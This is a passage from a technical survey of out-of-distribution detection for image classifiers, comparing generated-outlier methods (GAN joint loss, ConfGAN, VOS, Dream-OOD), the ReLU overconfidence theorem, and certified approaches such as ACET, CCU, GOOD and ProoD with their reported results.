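Lee and colleagues first checked where the generated samples fell. When trained on two Gaussian clusters in the plane, an ordinary GAN generated points in the dense centres, while their generator produced points around the edges. On MNIST, their generator's images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, although some still resembled new digits.

They then trained the 13-layer VGGNet jointly with a GAN. The table shows the percentage of OOD images rejected when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

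| Classes learned | OOD test inputs | Cross-entropy alone | Joint confidence loss | Joint loss with pull-away term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 49.1% |

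The joint loss improved the CIFAR-10 classifier's detection on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, whereas training with house numbers as outliers had made it slightly worse. For the house-number classifier, real photographs still worked slightly better as outliers than generated images, reaching 100.0% on both sets.

However, a CIFAR-10 detector that still accepts 61% of LSUN scenes is of little use. This classifier's two largest gains were on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, whose shrunken images may carry traces of the resizing. The gain was smaller on images of house numbers, which need no shrinking.

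Lee and colleagues also tried the uniform penalty with samples from an ordinary GAN trained beforehand. This often improved detection, but not always, and the joint loss did better on every pair of datasets. Since nothing in the ordinary GAN's loss pushes its samples away from the training data, this is some evidence that the extra term in the generator's loss helps.

The pull-away term in the last column of the table is an optional addition that makes the generated images more varied. It is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of images in a batch:

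PT = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} cos²(G(zᵢ), G(zⱼ))

The term equals 1 if all the generated images are identical and 0 if their pixel vectors are all at right angles to one another. Lee and colleagues reasoned that unfamiliar inputs occupy a much larger space than familiar ones, so outliers should be spread out. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the term raised the rejection rate by ten points on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN but removed the whole gain on house numbers, although the AUROC on house numbers rose from 66.8% to 69.5%. Lee and colleagues judged the benefit marginal or controversial and left the term out of their main method.

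### Gaps in the boundary

The generator had more help in the experiment with two Gaussian clusters than it would have in a real task. The classifier had already trained on outliers drawn from a box around the clusters, so it was uncertain in the right places before GAN training started. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) object in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody would need a generator if they already had such outliers.

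Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained classifier. After much tuning, the generator produced points close to the data, but they covered only part of the boundary and varied too little to improve detection. The same happened in three dimensions, with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere. They point out that the loss does not require the generator to cover the whole boundary. Both terms of the loss can be low even if every generated image comes from one small stretch of the boundary.

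This evidence consists of plots from toy problems, with no measurement of how much of the boundary the generator covers. Still, a generator that misses much of the boundary in two dimensions is unlikely to cover it for images with thousands of pixel values. The pull-away term pushes generated images apart, but it doesn't direct them to the parts of the boundary that the generator misses.

### One network for every test set

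Hendrycks and colleagues compared the joint loss with training on real outliers, using the code that Lee and colleagues had published. Lee and colleagues had tuned the method on the same kinds of OOD input that they tested on, which, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, meant training a new network for each kind. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings and used one network for all test sets, since no one can know in advance what inputs a deployed classifier will receive.

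A Wide ResNet was trained with the joint loss and then fine-tuned with real outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. FPR95 here is the share of normal images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| Classes learned | Measure | Ordinary training | Joint confidence loss | Joint loss, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
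| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the joint loss improved AUROC but worsened FPR95. The two can move in opposite directions because this version of FPR95 depends on the OOD images with the highest confidence. A generator that covers only part of the boundary may lower the confidence of most OOD images but leave a few unchanged. Detecting 95% of the OOD images then requires a confidence threshold so high that it also flags many normal images.

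Real outliers helped far more than generated ones. Training with a GAN first also showed no lasting benefit. In the main Outlier Exposure experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier that started from ordinary training reached an FPR95 of 9.5% and an AUROC of 97.8%, slightly better than the network first trained with a GAN. This comparison is rough because the training code differed.

Default settings may have put the GAN at a disadvantage, because GANs are sensitive to tuning. But part of the original gain probably came from a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 VGGNet, trained with the joint loss, had AUROCs of 66.8% to 75.1%, well below the 88.1% of the Wide ResNet with ordinary training, although the test sets differed.

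Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the joint loss on larger images or text because this type of GAN could not generate them reliably. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) applied it to image patches of up to 192 × 256 pixels showing cars, pedestrians and other road users. Training was unstable until they changed the architecture of both GAN networks. With ImageNet images as OOD inputs, they found the joint loss better than ordinary training. They kept the uniform target but wrote the penalty as KL(P ‖ U), the direction whose gradient becomes small when the classifier is very confident on an outlier.

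### Generating confident mistakes

The classifier learns little from outliers on which its predictions are already nearly uniform, because the penalty's gradients are small there. In the joint method, however, the generator lowers its loss by producing such images, so it moves away from those on which the classifier's predictions most need correction.

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's goal. Their generator, ConfGAN, produces images that the discriminator can recognize as unreal but that the classifier labels with high confidence. The classifier is then trained to make uniform predictions on these images, and the process repeats as the generator finds new confident mistakes. The method can therefore correct high confidence wherever the generator finds it, instead of relying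 on low confidence to spread from the boundary.

ConfGAN keeps the usual uniform penalty, KL(U ‖ P), for the classifier because its gradients are stronger. The generator instead maximizes KL(P ‖ U), which suits maximization because it is bounded. The generator could increase KL(U ‖ P) without limit by pushing a single class probability towards zero.

In one experiment, Sricharan and Srivastava used handwritten characters as the training data and pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. The joint method's generator produced complete characters, much like the training data. ConfGAN produced well-defined fragments of characters, and its classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on the clothing pictures themselves. With CIFAR-10 as the task, ConfGAN's AUROC was about 12% higher on average than the joint loss's across SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. The paper is short and presents these results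 only as charts, so it is hard to tell how stable they are.

### Outliers from an autoencoder

In a second paper, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) designed their method to cover the whole boundary. They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called its code, and whose decoder turns a code back into an image. For MNIST the code had eight numbers, so small changes to it move an image in at most eight directions. The researchers treat these as the directions in which digits naturally vary.

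MNIST images have 784 pixels, so there are 776 directions in which small changes to the eight-dimensional code can't move an image. The method makes one group of outliers by moving each training image a random distance in one of these directions, chosen at random. In practice, this mostly alters the background. It makes a second group by decoding codes at the edge of the training data, at the distance from the centre that encloses 95% of the training images. These outliers are distorted digits. Because any training image can be a starting point for the first group, the outliers can't all end up in one small region.

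| Classes learned | OOD test inputs | FPR95, joint confidence loss | FPR95, autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST digits 0 to 4 | MNIST digits 5 to 9 | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 87.4% | 4.1% |

The gains are large except on the closest pair, where the new method did slightly worse. Vernekar and colleagues also replaced the uniform penalty with a reject class, so either that change or the new outliers could have produced the improvement. The researchers tested only small greyscale images and left colour photographs for later work.

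### Outliers that are never images

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced virtual outlier synthesis, which generates outliers as features in the network's second-to-last layer rather than as images. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, with the same covariance for all classes. It then draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. The last layer computes logits for this point as it would for an image's features. The method updates the Gaussians as the features change during training.

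VOS replaces the uniform penalty with a loss based on the input's energy, −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ). The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. A small extra network converts the energy into a probability that the input is familiar, and the loss trains this probability to be high for real features and low for virtual outliers.

The main experiments used object detectors, which locate and classify several objects in one picture. Du and colleagues trained them on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and tested them on objects from COCO, another photograph collection. They tried several sources of outliers:

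| Source of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (threshold detector) | 83.45% |
| Images from a GAN, following Lee and colleagues | 83.67% |
| Gaussian noise in place of features | 85.98% |
| VOS | 88.70% |
| Real images from OpenImages, with the Outlier Exposure loss | 90.18% |

GAN images were hardly better than no outliers and worse than plain noise. Real outliers gave the highest AUROC, but only by 1.5 points, so VOS may be a reasonable substitute where no suitable dataset exists. The loss also changed between the last two rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers.

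In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 54.1% for a DenseNet trained with the GAN method, compared with 92.5% for ordinary training. For a Wide ResNet, they report an FPR95 of 37.30% and an AUROC of 89.60%. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained the same two figures, but with different test sets and the opposite FPR95 convention. If the numbers came from that paper, the apparent improvement over the ordinary network's FPR95 of 51.05% is not meaningful.

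### Outliers from a diffusion model

Diffusion models later made it possible to generate realistic outlier images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Stable Diffusion guides this process with a text prompt, which it first converts into a list of numbers called an embedding.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, replaced the text with points near the edge of the training data. Their method, Dream-OOD, has these steps:

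1. Train an image encoder that places each training image close to the embedding of its class name.
2. Find training images that lie far from their neighbours, since these are probably near the edge of the data.
3. Add random noise to their positions several times, and keep the result that lies furthest from the training data.
4. Give this point to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name's embedding, and let it generate a picture.

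The Dream-OOD researchers generated 1,000 outlier images for each of 100 ImageNet classes and trained a classifier with the same kind of energy-based loss as VOS, rather than the uniform penalty. They did the same for CIFAR-100. In the table, FPR95 is the percentage of out-of-distribution inputs mistaken for in-distribution ones when the detector correctly accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

| Method | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
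|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 48.1% | 90.0% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| GAN, following Lee and colleagues | 85.4% | 67.0% | 87.4% | 69.2% |
| VOS | 49.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 92.0% | 40.3% | 90.2% |

The GAN method made detection much worse on both datasets and reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.6% to 79.5%. Lee and colleagues saw no such drop in accuracy in their own experiments, so the cause may be unstable training or poor settings as much as a flaw in the loss.

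The results depended heavily on where the outliers lay relative to the training data. When the researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate outliers from the other 900 ImageNet classes, the AUROC on ImageNet-100 was 87.8%, lower than without any outliers. Adding too much noise to the embeddings also produced images too far from the training data to help. Mixing the embeddings of two classes tended to produce images that still belonged to a known class.

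Dream-OOD requires no outlier dataset, but it still depends on outside data because it generates its outliers with Stable Diffusion. That model was trained on five billion captioned images, many more than any Outlier Exposure experiment has used. Lee and colleagues' GAN used only the labelled training images.

### Generated and real outliers since 2024

Newer generators differ in where they place outliers. BOOD, as described in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), moves the features of training images just across the decision boundary, then uses a diffusion model to turn them into images. *ARES* (2025) argues that outliers modelled on the training data are too limited, so it generates them well beyond the boundary and trains an energy-based discriminator on them. *GOOD* (2025) steers the diffusion process towards unfamiliar images, without first aligning image features with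 text. About seven years after the joint loss, *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls finding diverse and representative outliers "a key challenge".

Some methods generate outliers because real outlier datasets have limits. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that real outliers help less when they are far from the inputs met at test time, and that many fields have no large, relevant collection of outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions between near-OOD inputs and the training classes, so it builds outliers from the features of the training data.

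Few photographs show a strange object lying on a road. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) therefore uses Stable Diffusion to add unfamiliar objects to ordinary street photographs, either on free stretches of road or in place of known objects. A second model marks where they are. The object detector then learns to find these objects explicitly, so the method does not use a uniform target.

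Generated outliers have worked better than real ones at least once in training toward uniform predictions. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers on three outlier sets and tested them on Tiny ImageNet. Generated images that closely resembled CIFAR-100 worked best, followed by CIFAR-10 images and then house numbers. But neither real set was a strong alternative, since each had already worked poorly as a source of outliers for a photograph classifier.

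The 2026 tests by Wan and colleagues compared VOS with a much stronger set of real outliers, taken from ImageNet. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, these outliers gave a far lower FPR95 than VOS on Tiny ImageNet, which is also taken from ImageNet. They had no advantage over points drawn from a Gaussian on CIFAR-10 images, which come from a different source.

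## Confidence far from the training data

The uniform penalty is useful only if low confidence spreads beyond the outliers used in training. Lee and colleagues assumed it would, based on an intuition they illustrated with points in a plane.

### Two experiments in the plane

Lee and colleagues drew two classes of points from two Gaussian distributions and trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units each. They treated the square from −50 to 50 in each direction as the whole input space. When they drew 100 outliers from this entire square, the classifier remained confident in regions near the labelled points where it should not have been. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only around the labelled points and made uniform predictions across the rest of the large square.

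Outlier density mostly explains the first result. The large square has an area of 10,000, so it contained one outlier per 100 units of area, while the small square had one per 16. Lee and colleagues expected that more outliers from the large square would fix the problem, but noted that real data might require an almost infinite number. The second result is more surprising, because there were no outliers between 20 and 50.

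Vernekar and colleagues got the opposite result with a network of the same size. Their two Gaussians had a standard deviation of 1 and were centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and all the outliers lay close to these clusters. The classifier was highly confident about many points elsewhere in the square from −50 to 50. It separated the data from the rest of the square well only when the outliers came from the whole square. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units or input dimensions. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, were confident at fewer distant points.

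The most likely explanation is that the two groups meant different things by "close". Lee and colleagues' outliers filled a square whose edges were at 20, so low confidence had to extend only two and a half times that far. Vernekar and colleagues' clusters reached about 3 units above and below the horizontal axis, and the top of the test square was more than 16 times that far from the axis. Lee and colleagues do not give the positions of their Gaussians, and both papers show their results as plots, so differences in scale or chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

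### Why ReLU networks become confident

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this kind of failure is inherent in the most common type of network. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, t) for an input t, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant.

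Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them forever. From then on, the logit of class k is

zₖ = α sₖ + aₖ

where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. If class m has the largest slope, its probability is

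pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(−α(sₘ − sₖ) + aₖ − aₘ))

Every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires that, in every linear region of the network, the functions for any two classes differ by more than a constant. Classes can then tie for the largest slope only along exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every ray. The theorem covers networks with convolutional and residual layers, max pooling and leaky ReLUs. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only delays the rise in confidence, because it divides every slope by the same number.

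The proof makes no assumption about the training loss, so the theorem also applies to networks trained with the uniform penalty. A possible exception is a network in which every unit of the last hidden layer outputs zero throughout an outer region, because the logits are then constant there and the theorem's condition fails. The penalty tends to shrink a network's features, so Lee and colleagues' network may have learned something like this. Hein and colleagues, however, find it hard to imagine identical slopes in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and they leave open how to enforce such slopes during training.

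### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier has two classes, with a labelled example of class A at −1 and one of class B at 1. The outliers are at −3 and 3. A small ReLU network can produce this gap between the logits of B and A:

z_B − z_A = 5x − 7.5 · max(0, x − 1) + 7.5 · max(0, −x − 1)

| Input x | Logit gap | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (labelled B) | 5 | 99.3% B |
| 3 (outlier) | 0 | 50% each |
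| 4 | −2.5 | 92.4% A |
| 5 | −5 | 99.3% A |

The network classifies both labelled examples correctly, and its uniform penalty is exactly zero. But at an input of 5, it is as confident as it is on the training data, and it predicts the class of the labelled example on the other side of the origin.

Another outlier, at 4, would rule out this solution, but the network could keep the gap at zero from 3 to 4 and still contain a unit that computes max(0, x − 6). That unit outputs zero at every training point, so it affects neither the loss nor the gradient. Adding more outliers would not solve the problem, because some inputs would always lie beyond the last one.

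Real training also leaves small errors, and these grow with distance. Suppose the outliers lie between 3 and 4, and the logit gap rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.2 across that range. The confidence there is at most 55%, and the penalty is at most 0.005. If the line continues, the gap at 50 is 4.8 and the confidence is 99.2%. Now suppose the outliers lie between 3 and 20, and the gap rises linearly from 0.03 to 0.2. The slope is a tenth as large, and the confidence at 50 is only 62%. A wide band of outliers therefore limits the slope much more than a narrow one, which is consistent with the difference between the two experiments in the plane.

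### Other network designs

The theorem concerns piecewise linear networks, but many current networks use smoother activation functions. One of these, GELU, is almost linear for large positive inputs and levels off near zero for large negative ones. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output still diverged on both sides.

Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, has a stronger effect. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such operation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The proof assumes training to convergence with squared error. In the paper's experiments with small networks, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalized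 ones soon levelled off.

Bounded outputs don't guarantee a uniform prediction. If the gap between a two-class classifier's logits levels off at 5 as inputs move away from the training data, its confidence levels off at 99.3%. The bound also depends on training, not just the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that some normalized networks fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs.

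### Images have bounded pixels

Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so images cannot move infinitely far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply to them directly. However, high confidence may appear long before the limit. Vernekar and colleagues argue that it only requires one logit to be sufficiently larger than the others, and in their experiment this happened within a bounded square.

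Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of uniform noise images until an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and between 8 and 29 for networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. On every dataset, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had confidences above 95%. Multiplying by 8 and clipping sets about seven eighths of the pixel values in uniform noise to full brightness, so these images are unusual, but a faulty camera could produce something similar.

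The joint confidence loss has a related weakness. Vernekar and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier trained with this loss on random points that were all as far from the origin as the farthest training digit. At the threshold that accepted 95% of digits, the classifier accepted 21.6% of these points but rejected all the uniform and Gaussian noise. The points include negative values, so they are not valid images, but the result shows that an input can receive high confidence without being extremely far from the origin.

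Training for low confidence on one ordinary image collection may also fail to lower confidence on another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with natural photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most OOD test sets but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits differ so much from photographs.

Some inputs have no natural bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow, such as the time at which a model predicts a patient's condition. It reports that predictions can reach their limiting distribution just a few years beyond the observed data.

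### Penalizing the worst nearby noise

Hein and colleagues tried two ways of lowering confidence on inputs unlike any real image. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses noise images as outliers. Half are training images with shuffled pixels, and half are uniform noise. The researchers blur both kinds and stretch the contrast.

CEDA replaces the uniform penalty with the logarithm of the confidence, ln(maxₖ pₖ), which is also smallest for a uniform prediction. Its gradient on the leading logit is 1 minus the confidence, so the gradient approaches zero when the classifier is very confident about an outlier. At logits of 10, 0 and 0, the gradient is 0.00009, compared with 0.667 for the uniform penalty. In practice, the choice of penalty seems to matter little when training starts from scratch.

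The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), also searches around each noise image z for the input on which the classifier is most confident. Its penalty is

max over u with |uⱼ − zⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j of ln(maxₖ pₖ(u))

Hein and colleagues used ε = 0.3, almost a third of the pixel range. They approximated the maximum with 40 steps of gradient ascent, returning to the allowed range after each step, and then trained the classifier to be less confident on the result. These are the mean confidences of their CIFAR-10 classifiers:

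| Test inputs | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst noise found nearby | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA made the classifier perfectly uncertain about noise, but a small search near the same noise still found images that it classified with almost 100% confidence. ACET prevented most of these failures. Neither method helped lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs of objects or classrooms.

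ACET had little effect on accuracy. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training, and its error on the other three datasets was within 0.3 points of ordinary training. It required more computation than ordinary training because every batch needed the 40-step search.

ACET does not guarantee low confidence, because its search can miss confident inputs nearby and ACET networks are still ReLU networks. When the researchers repeated the multiplication test, the median multiplier for MNIST rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. After clipping, the SVHN network was still overconfident on 50.2% of the images.

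### A guarantee from density estimates

A different approach is to change the classifier so that its predictions must become uniform far away. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, did this by building the formula for the ideal classifier into the model. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), predicts

P(y | x) = [p(x | i) · P(y | x, i) + λ · p(x | o) / K] / [p(x | i) + λ · p(x | o)]

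Here P(y | x, i) is an ordinary softmax prediction, p(x | i) and p(x | o) are estimated densities of the training data and the outliers, and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to normal inputs. CCU models each density as a mixture of 100 Gaussians and trains both mixtures together with the network.

The guarantee depends on making every outlier Gaussian wider than every Gaussian for the training data. Wide Gaussians fade more slowly, so at a great distance the outlier density always dominates. Suppose there is one of each, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 for the data and 2 for the outliers. The ratio of the two densities is

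p(x | i) / p(x | o) = 2 exp(−3x²/8)

With two classes and λ = 1, the confidence is at most 78.9% at x = 1, 53.2% at x = 3 and 50.01% at x = 5. This holds even if the softmax inside the model assigns 100% probability to one class. Meinke and Hein also give a formula for the distance at which confidence must fall below any chosen level above 1/K.

A second guarantee bounds the confidence on all inputs within a given distance of a point. The bound assumes that the input is as close as possible to the data Gaussians and as far as possible from the outlier Gaussians.

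For each of 200 uniform-noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest surrounding region in which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched the same regions for images on which other classifiers were confident. The table shows how often the search found an image with confidence above the median for test images.

| Training data | Ordinary | Joint confidence loss | Outlier Exposure | ACET | CCU |
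|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 43.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 89.5% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% |

The test favours CCU because the researchers chose regions where CCU could not fail. But Outlier Exposure failed every time, even though its AUROC on the unaltered noise was at least 97.6% on every dataset. Low confidence at a point is therefore weak evidence of low confidence at the inputs around it.

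CCU had an error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training and 4.7% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100 its error was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for ordinary training and 24.7% for Outlier Exposure. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 94.2%, about a point below Outlier Exposure. The larger drawback is that mixtures of Gaussians describe photographs poorly. CCU can use them to establish that noise is unfamiliar, but not that a picture of a truck is unfamiliar to a classifier of animals.

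### Certified bounds around outliers

An attacker can exploit this by slightly altering a realistic OOD image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore trains networks with a proven limit on their confidence around each outlier. Its method, GOOD, shares its name with an unrelated diffusion method from 2025.

GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each unit can take when every pixel may change by up to ε. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on the difference between any two logits. If no difference can exceed 1, a ten-class classifier's confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23.2%.

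For outliers, training lowers the largest of these limits instead of applying the uniform penalty. The limits can be very large early in training, so the loss uses a logarithm to damp them, and ε grows gradually. A version called GOOD₈₀ applies the worst-case loss to only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. The other 20% may resemble the training classes too closely for the classifier to treat their whole neighbourhood as unfamiliar.

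The table shows CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on CIFAR-100 images, with ε = 0.01, a barely visible change. "Attacked" is the AUROC after a search for the nearby version of each OOD image that makes the classifier most confident. "Guaranteed" is a proven lower limit on the AUROC for any such search.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
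| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| CCU | 91.6% | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Compared with ordinary training, Outlier Exposure improved detection on unaltered images but gave no protection against attacks. GOOD₁₀₀, which applies the worst-case loss to every outlier, guaranteed detection slightly better than chance, but its AUROC on unaltered images was 14 points lower than with ordinary training.

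The results were much better where the training data and outliers differed clearly. For house numbers, GOOD₁₀₀ had 96.3% accuracy, and its guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on all four OOD test sets for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. An MNIST classifier trained with GOOD₁₀₀ had a mean confidence of 27.1% on handwritten letters, compared with 87.9% for Outlier Exposure. But its guaranteed AUROC on letters was only 3.3% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

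Accuracy appears unaffected in the table because every method used the same kind of relatively shallow network. Interval bounds become loose in deeper networks, which limits GOOD to architectures that are less accurate to begin with. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained GOOD₈₀ on CIFAR-10 and measured 87.4% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for Outlier Exposure on a ResNet-18.

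The paper's method, ProoD, avoids this drawback by using two networks. A small one estimates the probability p(i | x) that an input is in-distribution, and interval bounds limit this estimate around outliers. A separate classifier of any size predicts the classes. ProoD combines their outputs using the formula for the ideal classifier, which mixes the class predictions with the uniform distribution according to p(i | x).

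Even if an attack makes the large classifier fully confident, the combined confidence cannot exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(i | x). With ten classes, if the small network's estimate p(i | x) stays below 0.2 throughout the neighbourhood, the limit is 28%. The small network is trained first and stays fixed while the classifier trains with the uniform penalty. If both trained together, the small network could raise its estimates to increase confidence on labelled images, and the guarantee would be lost.

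ProoD also makes confidence fall to 1/K far from the data. All the weights in the small network's last layer are negative. As an input moves outwards, the ReLU outputs that feed this layer grow in proportion to distance, so the network's output falls without limit and p(i | x) tends to zero. This linear growth makes ordinary ReLU networks overconfident, but here it lowers confidence. The proof requires at least one of those ReLU outputs to keep growing, and at least one did in every case the researchers checked.

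| Classifier and OOD images | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine animal types from ImageNet; flowers | Outlier Exposure | 97.1% | 96.9% | 0% |
| | ProoD | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-100; SVHN | Outlier Exposure | 77.3% | 92.3% | 0% |
| | ProoD | 77.2% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 77.3% | 77.4% | 0% |
| | ProoD | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.3% |

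ProoD barely reduces accuracy or ordinary detection performance, but its guarantees are modest. On CIFAR-100 the guaranteed AUROC is far below chance. Attacks pushed the measured AUROC to within 0.1 points of it, so the guarantee is low because the detector is weak, not because the bound is loose. Meinke and colleagues also found that no current method, including ProoD, gives a useful limit on the false positive rate under attack. The guaranteed AUROC therefore gives little protection to a user who has to choose one threshold.

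The same experiments cast doubt on ACET's earlier success. In the 2020 table, an attack lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 74.5%, but in the later tests the AUROC fell to 4.0%. The two sets of tests used different networks and outliers, and Meinke and colleagues found that ACET sometimes produced almost no robustness. They also used a wider range of attacks, because a network's output can be so flat around an outlier that the gradient is zero and can't guide the attack.

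More recent methods seek guarantees in other ways. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a diffusion model to remove noise from an input, then certifies the detector's score. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) measures the distance between an input's features and those of its nearest training example. Its guarantee covers adversarial images only if the alteration exceeds a minimum size, whereas GOOD and ProoD cover alterations below a maximum size.

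*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses a more empirical method, which adds a bonus to an input's score if that score remains stable. Some far-OOD inputs have low scores that also hardly vary, so the method adds the bonus only when an input's median score is above the level that 95% of in-distribution validation inputs exceed.

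## Whether uniform is the right target

Most of the methods so far change the outliers or the network but still train toward a probability of 1/K for every class. Wan and colleagues dispute that target. A school bus belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, but it looks much more like a truck than like a cat, and a uniform target gives both classes the same probability. They call this effect over-softening and argue that it makes OOD inputs harder to detect.

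Proposition 1 in the paper shows that the penalty shrinks every gap between an outlier's logits when the logits of that one input are changed directly. In a real network, a training step changes weights that all inputs share, so the logits for a school bus also depend on what the network learns from trucks.

### Why shared weights matter

Suppose one input has last-layer features F and another has features F′. If the second input's gradient for logit k is g′ₖ, a step of size η on its loss changes logit k of the first input by

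−η (F · F′) g′ₖ

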